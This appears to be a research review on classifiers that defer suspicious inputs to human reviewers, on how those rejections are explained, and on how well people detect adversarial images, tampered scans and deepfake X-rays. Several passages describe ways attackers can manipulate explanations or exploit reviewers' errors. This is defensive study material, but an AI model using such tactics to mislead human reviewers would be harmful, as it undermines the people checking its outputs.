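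The deterrent effect depends on the loss from abstaining and on how far applicants find it worthwhile to change their inputs. If abstaining adds more than half the loss of a mistake, the best rejection zone in this example is only half as wide, and some unqualified applicants get through. If the largest worthwhile change is more than 4, no rejection zone reduces the loss. If it is from 2 to 4, a reject option can increase the average amount by which unqualified applicants change their inputs.

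Someone who alters images by computer may be able to make a larger change with almost no effort, unless the change has to stay inconspicuous. The analysis also assumes that an applicant gains nothing when the system abstains, so it doesn't cover an attacker who wants to overload the reviewers and therefore gains from every deferred case.

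## How is a rejection explained to the reviewer?

Most methods for explaining a rejection show which changes to the input would have led the system to accept it, or which would still have led to a rejection. Researchers developed these methods for uncertain inputs and tested them mainly on small tables of measurements. These methods are poorly suited to adversarial images because the smallest change that gets a tampered image accepted may be too small to see. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the explanation.

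### What the reviewer needs to know

A case file can contain three different things:

- **The withheld answer** is what the system would have returned, such as "gibbon, 70%".
- **The reason for the refusal** is the score that fell on the wrong side of the threshold, and whatever in the input caused it.
- **Evidence of tampering** is something a person can check, such as a link that displays a bank's address but leads somewhere else.

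A system can have a clear reason to reject an ambiguous input that shows no sign of tampering. A detector's score alone is weak evidence of an attack, because most rejected inputs are clean.

Most research on explaining AI systems concerns the answers they give. In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to explain a classifier's refusals to answer. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this.

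### Conformal credibility

An explanation of a refusal depends on the score behind it. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, reject an input x when its certainty r(x) is below a threshold θ. Their method works with any certainty score, but in their experiments they used conformal credibility, which compares the input with labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on:

1. Set aside some labelled examples as a calibration set.
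2. For each one, take the highest probability the classifier gives to any wrong label and subtract the probability it gives to the correct label. The result is the example's non-conformity, which is positive if the classifier gets the example wrong.
3. For a new input, calculate the non-conformity of every possible label as if that label were correct.
4. For each label, count the calibration examples whose non-conformity is at least as high, and divide by the size of the calibration set plus one. This gives the label's p-value.
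5. Take the largest p-value as the credibility, and reject the input if it is below θ.

Suppose an email filter chooses between "phishing" and "benign". An email asking the recipient to pay an invoice comes from an address the recipient has written to before, but it links to a website registered three weeks ago. The classifier gives "phishing" 55% and "benign" 45%, so the non-conformity is −0.10 for "phishing" and 0.10 for "benign". Of 99 calibration emails, seven score −0.10 or higher and four score 0.10 or higher. The p-values are therefore 7/100 and 4/100, and the credibility is 0.07. If θ is 0.10, the filter rejects the email and passes it to the security team.

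A threshold of 0.10 rejects at most about one clean email in ten, as long as new emails resemble the calibration set. Artelt and Hammer chose θ by plotting accuracy against the rejection rate and looking for the bend in the curve, where further rejections start to improve accuracy much less.

This version of credibility depends only on the gap between the two highest class probabilities, so an attacker can raise it the same way they raise confidence.

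### One email, three explanations

#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led the system to accept the input. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

minimise Σ_i |x′_i − x_i|, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

Adding up the absolute changes favours solutions that leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

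For the invoice email, the counterfactual might be that the filter would have accepted it if the linked website had been two years old. The classifier would then have given "benign" 80%, and the credibility would have risen to 0.15. But an input can have several counterfactuals. The filter might also have accepted the email, but as phishing, if the sender had been a stranger. The formula requires the system only to accept the altered input, not to label it correctly.

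Artelt and colleagues worked out fast ways to find counterfactuals for learning vector quantization. This type of classifier stores a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and gives an input the label of the nearest one.

#### Local surrogate models

Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, explain a rejection with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the more complicated reject option near the rejected input. They generate variants of that input, record which ones the system also rejects, and train a small decision tree to predict the result. The explanation is either a list of the features that matter most in the tree or a counterfactual calculated from it. The method only needs to submit inputs to the system, so it works with any classifier and any reject option.

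For the invoice email, the program might vary the age of the website, the sender's history, the attachments and the time of arrival. The tree might then show that the filter rejects emails from known senders if they link to websites less than six months old. This is more informative than the counterfactual because it shows that the sender's history and the age of the website are conflicting clues.

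#### Semifactuals

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have led to acceptance, in the form "even if this had been different, the system would still have rejected the input". Artelt and Hammer look for the altered input x′ that minimises

C₁·max(r(x′) − θ, 0) + C₂·max(r(x) − r(x′), 0) + C₃·max(n − μ, 0) − C₄·‖x′ − x‖₂ + C₅·m

Each constant C sets the importance of one aim:

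- The first term penalises an x′ that the system would accept.
- The second penalises an x′ that is less certain than the original, since it would be no surprise that the system rejects it too.
- The third penalises changing more features than a chosen limit μ, where n is the number changed.
- The fourth rewards large changes, because "even if" is uninteresting when the change is tiny.
- The fifth penalises the reuse of features from earlier semifactuals, where m is the number reused. The program can then produce several different explanations one after another.

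Suppose removing the email's attachment would raise its credibility from 0.07 to 0.08. The new value is still below the threshold of 0.10 and no lower than before, so the first two terms are zero. The first semifactual is then "even if the email had had no attachment, the filter would still have rejected it". The second has to use another feature, such as the time of arrival.

Artelt and Hammer point out that semifactuals can show people where effort would be wasted, but can also create the false impression that nothing would change the outcome. Another danger for a security reviewer is that an attachment with no effect on the rejection could still contain malware.

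### How well these methods find the cause

The three studies used nearly the same test on the same four data tables, which describe 178 wines, 118 liver patients, 569 breast tumours and more than 50,000 pregnancies. Each case has 12 to 30 numerical features. The researchers added random noise to 30% of the features and explained the cases that the system had accepted without the noise but rejected with it. They then checked how many of the noisy features appeared in each explanation.

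The table shows the range of average results across data sets and classifiers.

| Explanation | Features in the explanation | Noisy features found |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual for prototype classifiers | 1.9 to 26 | 45% to 100% |
| Surrogate: most important features | 1.1 to 5.2 | 18% to 58% |
| Surrogate: counterfactual | 0.5 to 1.4 | 4% to 50% |
| Semifactual | about 1 | 8% to 21% |

For the baseline in the first row, Artelt and colleagues took the nearest training example that the system accepts and used it as the counterfactual. This found 100% of the noisy features in every test, usually by changing all the features. An explanation that includes every feature automatically includes the noisy ones, and the tests didn't measure how many harmless features the explanations included.

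The surrogates missed many noisy features, partly because the method favours short explanations. The tree also sometimes imitated the system poorly. On the liver data, with one type of classifier, it reproduced the system's rejection of the original input in only 31% of cases. An average of less than one changed feature means that some counterfactuals contained no change.

Semifactuals should include few of the noisy features, because they are meant to show features that didn't cause the rejection. But a low share is weak evidence of success, because four of the 13 wine features were noisy and an explanation with a single feature could include at most a quarter of them. In the two hardest combinations of data and classifier, the method found a valid semifactual less than half the time.

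Random noise is also an imperfect standard. One noisy feature may be enough to cause a rejection, in which case an explanation is correct to leave out the others. The noise wasn't designed to fool the classifier, so the tests don't show whether the methods would identify features that an attacker had altered. The tests also involved no human participants, and both the counterfactual and semifactual papers call for user studies.

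### Explanations with a guarantee

A surrogate can behave differently from the system it imitates, so its explanations can be wrong. Fernandes and Rocha (2026) avoid this in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* by using abductive explanations. Each one gives the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the rejection, whatever values the other features take. The method applies to linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and reject the input if the total lies between two thresholds.

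Suppose the email filter calculates

score = 2a − 2b + 0.2c

from the newness of the website (a), the familiarity of the sender (b) and the size of the attachment (c), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejects scores between −0.5 and 0.5. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is between 0.2 and 0.4 for any attachment, so the newness of the website and the familiarity of the sender are enough to guarantee rejection. Neither would be enough alone.

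Real explanations are much longer. On Spambase, a collection of emails described by 57 features, Fernandes and Rocha needed an average of 44 features to explain a rejection and 28 to explain an answer. A rejection usually takes more features because they have to keep the score from crossing either threshold. For one rejected handwritten digit, which might have been a 3 or an 8, the explanation contained 417 of the 784 pixels. Some of these pixels can lie outside the digit, because the model may use the background. A reviewer could learn little from such a picture.

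Anchors, a popular method that relies on sampling, used about two features for the rejected emails and none for the rejected digits. Its explanations are easier to read, but neither Anchors nor surrogates guarantee that their explanations are correct.

### Similar examples and heat maps

Showing the reviewer similar cases avoids the need to name features. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2023), in *I do not know! but why?*, added "factual" explanations of this kind to counterfactuals and semifactuals, and tested all three on six data sets. For the invoice email, the reviewer might see two genuine invoices from the same supplier and one known fraud.

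*L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2024) uses the same comparison to decide on a rejection and to explain it. The system looks for the nearest altered input that would receive a different label, and rejects the original if the two are too close. On one data set, this raised accuracy on the answered cases from 72% to 83%, but the system rejected almost 60% of the cases.

The usual way to explain an image classifier's answer is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that contributed most to it. According to McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, people generally can't recognise adversarial images by looking at them, and therefore rely on such maps. Users of their prototype tool see a picture with a map from Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, and label the picture "poisoned" or "benign". A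 detection model then learns from these labels. McCoppin and colleagues had not yet tested which explanations users find convincing, or whether more robust explanations improve users' performance.

A map of the evidence for a classifier's answer might reveal an attack by highlighting something a person would consider irrelevant, but it doesn't explain why the detector rejected the input. If a detector rejected the altered panda image because its features were unusual, a map of the evidence for "gibbon" wouldn't show which features were unusual.

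### Rejecting answers with poor explanations

A system can also refuse to answer because it cannot explain its answer well. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues do this in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) with REX, a reworked version of a method they had called ULER. People rate a set of explanations as good or poor, and a small classifier learns to predict the ratings. If the predicted quality is too low, REX withholds both the answer and the explanation.

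REX examines how much weight the explanation gives each feature, and two automatic measures of the explanation's quality. Faithfulness is whether the features it ranks highest drive the model's answer. Stability is whether repeated explanations of the same answer are similar.

On five data sets with simulated ratings, REX had an AUC of 67% to 99% and beat every alternative. But the comparison favoured REX, because the simulated ratings depended partly on faithfulness and stability, which were also inputs to REX.

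The test with real people is more convincing. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a football shot would score, and five people rated each of 1,050 explanations. REX predicted which explanations they would consider good with an AUC of 64%, compared with 46% for rejecting on the model's confidence and 39% for rejecting unusual inputs. A system that rejects uncertain or unusual cases may therefore still give people many explanations they find poor. But 64% is not much better than guessing, and the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed.

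REX is not a defence against attacks, and Stradiotti and colleagues didn't test it as one. An attacker who produced a wrong answer with a plausible explanation would probably go undetected.

### When the smallest change is invisible

The formula for a counterfactual is almost the same as the one for an adaptive attack. Both are used to find the smallest change that gets an input past the threshold, although the attacker also has to keep the wrong label. The change is often tiny, as it was in many of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors, so the reviewer might see two pictures that look identical, with a note that the system would have accepted the second.

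The counterfactual can even point toward the wrong label. Suppose a system rejects an altered image of a panda because the classifier gives "gibbon" only 70% and the threshold is 80%. The nearest image the system would accept is probably a slightly stronger version of the attack, with "gibbon" at 80%, because "panda" has at most 30% and would have to rise much further.

Semifactuals and surrogates have a related difficulty with images, because changing one pixel is hardly ever meaningful in the way that changing one column in a table can be. A program can instead divide the image into regions and test how each one affects the rejection. This might locate an adversarial patch, but it would be less useful for faint noise spread over the whole image.

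Emails are a better fit because people can understand their features. But an explanation that helps a reviewer can also help an attacker. If the sender learned that the filter would have accepted a link to an older website, they could buy an older website. Explanations of rejections should therefore go to the reviewer, not to whoever submitted the input.

### How an attacker can shape the explanation

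*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sets out which attacks could still work when a person sees the input, the model's answer and an explanation. Its framework compares the model's answer with the correct one, and the explanation with the one a person would give. The table applies this framework to a photograph of a panda.

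| Model's answer | Explanation | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Misleading | "Panda", with the bamboo highlighted |
| Wrong | Supports the wrong answer | "Gibbon", with the long limbs highlighted |
| Wrong | Supports a third answer | "Gibbon", with a patch of water highlighted |
| Wrong | Fits the true answer | "Gibbon", with the dark fur highlighted |

Vadillo and colleagues consider the second row the most direct extension of an ordinary adversarial attack, because the explanation appears to justify the model's mistake. The third is the hardest to carry out unnoticed. The fourth works best when the explanation is ambiguous, such as dark fur, which both animals can have.

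The choice of attack depends on the reviewer's expertise. Any of these attacks might fool someone who knows nothing about the subject. To fool a reviewer with some knowledge, the explanation has to match what is visible in the input or fit the model's answer. An expert would notice a plain mistake, so the attacker needs an ambiguous input, such as a photograph of two objects where the explanation highlights the less important one.

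The framework also includes an attack that exploits the expert's mistakes. If a doctor misreads a scan that the model would have classified correctly, an attacker can alter the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor. Vadillo and colleagues call this "human error confirmation".

How an attacker could manipulate an explanation also depends on its type. They could make a saliency map highlight everything equally, or make a counterfactual recommend changes to irrelevant features. The framework is conceptual and includes no experiments with reviewers. It also deals with explanations of answers rather than rejections. In a system that defers suspicious cases, the attacker has already failed to get an automatic answer, so a misleading explanation might be their remaining chance to influence the decision.

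Vadillo and colleagues cite five papers in which small changes to an input drastically altered the explanation but left the label the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes the reverse, in which the label changes and the explanation stays similar. McCoppin and colleagues show an adversarial image whose explanation map reveals the attacker's target class, and another whose manipulated map hides it. *eXIAA* (2025) argues that attacks on explanations could be more dangerous than ordinary attacks in some situations. One reason may be that checking the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal an attack that changes only the explanation.

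*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) distinguishes these altered inputs from attacks on the model's training, which make the model produce misleading explanations without changing its accuracy. Someone who only submits an image can't interfere with the training, but a dishonest model supplier could.

Many explanation methods depend on the gradient. The boundary between two classes can be so uneven that a slight change to the input greatly changes the gradient's direction, which lets an attacker change the explanation. Grad-CAM and other gradient-based methods are particularly easy to manipulate this way.

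### Defences for explanations

The proposed defences are less developed than the attacks:

- **More stable explanations.** McCoppin and colleagues cite methods that make maps harder to manipulate. They warn that the problem remains for analysts who look at unfamiliar classes or use traditional maps.
- **Adversarial training.** This often makes an image classifier's features easier for people to interpret, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). In other kinds of data, it can make explanations less faithful to the model.
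- **Models that explain themselves.** *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) tests a model that produces its explanation together with its answer. The tests included attempts to change the explanation without changing the label, but they don't establish that the model can withstand an adaptive attack. Other researchers have already manipulated the explanations of classifiers that compare inputs with prototypes.
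- **Comparison with human attention.** A program can predict where people would look in a picture and compare this with the map. McCoppin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch could indicate a manipulated image, a faulty model or an object that doesn't stand out. But attackers can also fool the programs that predict human attention.

Abductive explanations are safer in one respect, because they are always correct about the model's rule. But they explain how the rule applies to the altered input, so even a correct explanation can mislead a reviewer when the model has been fooled.

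### What a useful case file would contain

The following contents are an inference from this evidence, not a design that any of these researchers tested:

- **The original input and its history.** The reviewer should see the input exactly as it arrived, with its source and any similar inputs from the same or other accounts. An attacker who alters a picture doesn't automatically control these records.
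- **The rule that caused the rejection.** The file should state whether the input was ambiguous, unusual or suspected of tampering. It should also give the share of similar rejections that turned out to be attacks, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake a routine false alarm for a probable attack.
- **Evidence that a person can check.** For an image, this could be the classifier's answers before and after squeezing. A change from "gibbon, 98%" to "panda, 70%" is easier to interpret than a suspicion score. For the invoice email, it could be the address behind the link and the supplier's usual bank details.
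- **A counterfactual only if the change is visible and meaningful.** Otherwise, the file should say that an invisible change would have led to acceptance. This suggests that the decision is fragile, though not that anyone has tampered with the input.
- **The withheld answer, separate from the evidence.** The file should label the answer and its saliency map as the output of a model that may have been fooled.

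The file also has to be short. A reviewer with two minutes for each case can compare two answers or check a link, but can't study 44 features of an email.

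## How well do people judge adversarial inputs?

People usually name a slightly altered picture correctly if they have time to look at it. They are much less reliable at noticing the alteration, and without help they seldom predict that a classifier will get the picture wrong. The experiments below measure skills that a reviewer would need, but none used cases that a detector had deferred, so they don't show how well a review system works.

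With the altered panda photograph, naming means saying it shows a panda, noticing means spotting the added noise, and predicting means expecting the network to answer something other than "panda". An operator who only wants the right label needs a reviewer who can name the picture, even if the reviewer doesn't notice the attack. The reviewer must also notice the alteration if the operator wants to catch the attacker, or if the alteration has changed what the picture shows. Predicting is useful to someone who supervises many automatic answers and has to choose which to overrule.

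### Naming the picture

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people on an online work platform looked at handwritten digits, some of which an attack had altered to fool a neural network. They could still recognise the great majority of the altered digits, although the attack could change up to about 14% of a picture.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to mislead people with altered pictures. They designed each alteration to fool ten classifiers at once, and blurred the classifiers' input roughly as the eye blurs the outer parts of a scene. The alteration budget was 32/255, large enough for the noise to be visible on the screen. The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels,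 such as "cat" and "dog".

Any noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested the same noise turned upside down, which hardly ever fools a classifier. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on those with upside-down noise. In another test, neither of the available labels was right. For example, a participant might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". People chose the attacker's label more than half of the time in all three groups of pictures, so the noise did more than hide details.

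The effect was small, however. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, and estimates that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with upside-down noise. About 50 other people, who judged cats and dogs without a time limit, were wrong on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures. Some of that difference may be because strong noise covers the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. With a budget of 16/255, people made relatively few mistakes in naming single pictures.

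Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for a subtler influence. In each of three experiments, about 390 people compared two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. For example, they chose which of two nearly identical omelettes looked more like a cat. With a budget of 2/255, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the class in question 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to build the attack did so 85.3% of the time. The attack therefore does influence people, but this test used questions that the obvious content of the picture couldn't settle, whereas a reviewer deciding between "omelette" and "cat" has a much easier task.

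Extra time doesn't help if the alteration changes the evidence, because a person can read the altered input correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes a system that adds lung cancers to three-dimensional CT scans or removes them. Three radiologists diagnosed a mix of 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where the system had added it, and judged patients healthy in 94% of the cases where it had removed it. A leading screening model was wrong on every tampered scan.

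### Noticing added noise

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants first saw examples of strong and weak noise. Each then judged ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four altered with noise budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They almost always missed the weakest noise, but noticed it more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

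The researchers suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. That seems too optimistic about reviewers, because the test made the noise easy to spot. Participants knew what kind to look for, four fifths of the images contained it, and every photograph also appeared in a clean version.

Other attacks at the same budget were harder to spot. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants knew they were looking for alterations, and half of their 50 images were altered. They identified 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which used photographs of faces, people picked out the altered image 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255.

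The budget limits the size of a change but is a poor guide to how visible its pattern is. In a second test from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people each looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and selected the 20 that seemed most altered. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were altered, so someone choosing at random would have selected 50% from each attack on average. The percentages rank the attacks by visibility but aren't detection rates.

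Human detection rates vary even more for adversarial patches. *IAP* (2025) tested 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom already knew about adversarial examples. They compared clean images with patched versions and identified the altered image 94.5% of the time when the patch was ordinary, but only 4.2% of the time when it was designed to blend in.

Attackers can also ignore perturbation budgets and recolour an object or redraw part of a scene. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six such attacks with 346 people who had passed checks of colour vision and comprehension. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All six attacks were noticeable on average, although earlier work had described such attacks as imperceptible.

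The least noticeable attack, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same test, but it fooled the classifier in only 8% of attempts. The most successful attack, which recoloured whole scenes, fooled the classifier 92% of the time and had an average rating of −1.69. Across the six attacks, there was no consistent trade-off between being hard to notice and fooling the classifier. The classifier had undergone adversarial training, which may have made more obvious changes necessary to fool it.

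Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the pictures. For four of the attacks, it rated 89% to 95% of the altered pictures negatively, and it rated 96% of the real pictures positively. But it rated only 29% of the AdvPP pictures negatively. An automatic check like this would have been least useful against AdvPP, which people also found hardest to notice. Newer models may do better.

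### Noticing changed anatomy

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from those of patients with cancer. Their diagnostic model had correctly classified 363 test images, and the altered versions changed its diagnosis in 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer changed the diagnosis in 95.5% of cases, and inserting it did so in 65.5%.

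Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real. They first looked at 200 real mammograms to get used to the format, and then at 218 real and 218 fake ones, without knowing the proportions. The fakes were a random selection, so some wouldn't have fooled the model. The specialists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

In the training session, each specialist studied 100 pairs of real and fake images, with a picture of the difference between the two. Nobody told them what to look for. They then judged 440 new images, half of them fake.

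| Reader | Years of experience | Fakes identified: before training | Fakes identified: after training | Real images recognised: before training | Real images recognised: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only Reader 3 clearly benefited from the training. Reader 2 caught 14 more of every hundred fakes but also rejected 16 more of every hundred real images, so the training seems to have made her more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Reader 5 got worse at finding fakes. On average, the five readers identified 49% of fakes after the training, up from 46%, and recognised 78% of real images, down from 83%.

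Zhou and colleagues still consider training worthwhile, and a better course might well have a larger effect, since this one offered no explanations. They expect the extra false alarms to be tolerable in a clinic, but that depends on how rare the fakes are. In the earlier example's queue of 50,000 clean cases and 39 adversarial ones, reviewers with Reader 4's accuracy would recognise about 28 of the attacks and also call about 3,000 clean cases fake.

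Spending more time on each image didn't make up for the difficulty of judging it. Before training, the most accurate reader, Reader 4, spent about seven seconds per image, while the two least accurate, Readers 2 and 5, spent about 14 and 19 seconds. Five readers are too few to show that speed helps, but the results suggest that giving a struggling reviewer more time may not be enough.

#### Why added noise is easier to handle

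A reviewer who classifies an image correctly can catch a model's mistake without detecting the noise that caused it. The noise may be invisible, but it leaves the anatomy in a scan unchanged. If it makes a model report cancer in a scan that looks healthy, a radiologist can see that the diagnosis doesn't fit the image.

If an attacker inserts a realistic tumour into a scan, the model's diagnosis will match the image but be wrong about the patient. A radiologist who reads the scan carefully will probably make the same mistake. The only ways to discover the attack are to notice something artificial about the tissue or to use information from outside the image. Zhou and colleagues point out that the patient's history and earlier scans could reveal that someone had replaced the whole image. A small change to a genuine scan is harder to catch this way, because the rest of the scan still matches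 the patient.

#### Generated X-rays

A newer study tested X-rays that AI had generated from scratch. They pose the same problem for someone trying to recognise a fake, although they weren't attacks on a classifier. Particle.news reports in *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half real and half generated. Only 41% suspected any fakes before the researchers told them. Once they knew, their average accuracy was about 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%.

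Neither radiologists nor AI models could easily tell real X-rays from generated ones, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). RSNA also reports that years of experience made no difference, which agrees with the mammogram results. Radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated X-rays, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. The fakes therefore showed the conditions they were supposed to show.

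The gap between suspecting nothing and 75% accuracy is a reason to tell reviewers why they have been sent a case. A radiologist normally reads a scan for signs of disease and may not consider that it could be fake. However, attaching a warning to thousands of clean cases could make reviewers generally suspicious, as Reader 2 was after training.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out a classifier's mistakes. They recruited 1,800 people across eight experiments. In most of these, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. The pictures included altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as objects.

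Between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. These percentages count people, so they don't measure how often each person agreed with the machine. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) shows how misleading this can be. In one experiment, participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 pictures, so someone guessing at random would match the machine about once. Anyone who matched it at least twice counted as agreeing with it, even if they disagreed on the other 46 pictures. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine.

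Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people chose the machine's label:

| Pictures | Choices | Agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Meaningless patterns, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Meaningless patterns, with every label available | 48 | 10% | 2% |
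| Coloured static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 60% | 50% |

People often agreed with a network's labels only slightly more than chance would predict, and they may have relied on simple clues such as colour. For example, a network had labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues asked people to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a shape. Across ten sets of labels chosen in a similar way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. With randomly chosen labels, they agreed 49.8% of the time. Some other kinds of adversarial image produced no agreement beyond chance.

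Guessing the classifier's label might help a reviewer with a patch, because some patches look like small versions of the object the attacker wants the classifier to report. It is less promising for altered digits, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. Their participants also knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, whereas a supervisor first has to suspect that it will.

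### Predicting that the model will be wrong

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people expect a classifier's mistakes, and whether explanations help. The study used natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but a classifier confidently mislabels. It also used ordinary photographs, some of which the classifier got right and some wrong.

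For each picture, participants chose which of two labels the classifier would give it. If the classifier was wrong, the choices were its answer and the correct label. In one example, the picture showed an accordion and the classifier's answer was "breastplate". To predict this, participants had to decide that the classifier would mislabel an object they could plainly see.

The 160 participants were divided equally among four conditions. One group saw no explanations, and another saw saliency maps. A third saw four example pictures chosen to teach them how the classifier distinguished the two labels, and the last group saw both maps and examples. The paper gives the results as coefficients of a logistic regression, a model in which the effects add up on a scale called log-odds. A total of z corresponds to a probability of

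1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For natural adversarial images without explanations, z is −1.06, which gives 26%. Maps add 1.01, for a total of −0.05 and a probability of 49%. Examples add 0.46, for a total of −0.60 and a probability of 35%. The same calculation for the other conditions gives these rates for a typical participant and picture category:

| Type of picture | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
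|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

The 26% is well below the 50% that guessing would have given. When the classifier was wrong, people expected it to give the correct answer about three quarters of the time. Folke and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that a machine will classify a picture as a person would. The same tendency explains the 97% in the last row, since anyone who always expects the classifier to be right will do very well on pictures it classifies correctly.

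Saliency maps helped most, probably because they showed when the classifier was relying on an odd part of the picture. Folke and colleagues say that maps improved predictions about four times as much as examples did, but the coefficients imply gains of 23 points for maps and 10 for examples. Adding examples to the maps brought no further benefit.

Even with maps, people predicted only about half of the classifier's mistakes on adversarial images, and they doubted more of its correct answers. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures and gets 50 natural adversarial images wrong. The table's rates would give the following results:

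| Explanation | Mistakes that people predict, of 50 | Correct answers that people doubt, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26 |
| Saliency maps | 24 | 50 |
| Examples | 18 | 110 |

Maps would help people find 11 or 12 more mistakes but also lead to about 25 more unnecessary doubts, which may be a worthwhile trade-off. Examples would help them find five more mistakes but lead to about 85 more doubts.

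These figures may not apply to deliberate attacks. Folke and colleagues chose natural images partly because they expected them to be harder to predict than artificially altered ones, where people can often see the distortion. If they were right, people would do better on obvious attacks than these results suggest. But nobody had tampered with the maps in this experiment, and manipulating a map could remove the clue that made it useful.

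### Trusting the machine too much

People who expect an AI system to be right may accept its answer without looking closely. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research on what makes people rely on AI advice. People trust a system more as it becomes more accurate, but a few conspicuous mistakes can quickly destroy that trust. People who are confident in their own judgement defer to AI less, even when its confidence is very high. Under tight deadlines, people tend to follow AI advice because they have no time to check it.

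The effect of high stakes is less clear. Some studies that Fan and colleagues cite found that people use AI more when mistakes have serious consequences, while others found that people inspect its output more carefully or prefer their own judgement. An operator therefore can't assume that reviewers will be more careful just because a case is important.

Trust also depends on how the system performed in earlier cases, so the timing of an attack can matter. If the system has been right for some time, people may check it less carefully and miss a serious mistake. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, a few well-timed attacks could influence decisions more than frequent ones, because frequent mistakes made the simulated person stop following the AI. The simulations had no human participants, so the result depends on how well the researchers modelled trust.

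When a system defers a case, the reviewer knows that it withheld its answer as unreliable, which should make blind acceptance less likely. But if the case file shows that answer, it may still influence how the reviewer reads an unclear picture. After a long run of false alarms, reviewers can also lose trust in the detector and might reasonably conclude that a rejection means very little.

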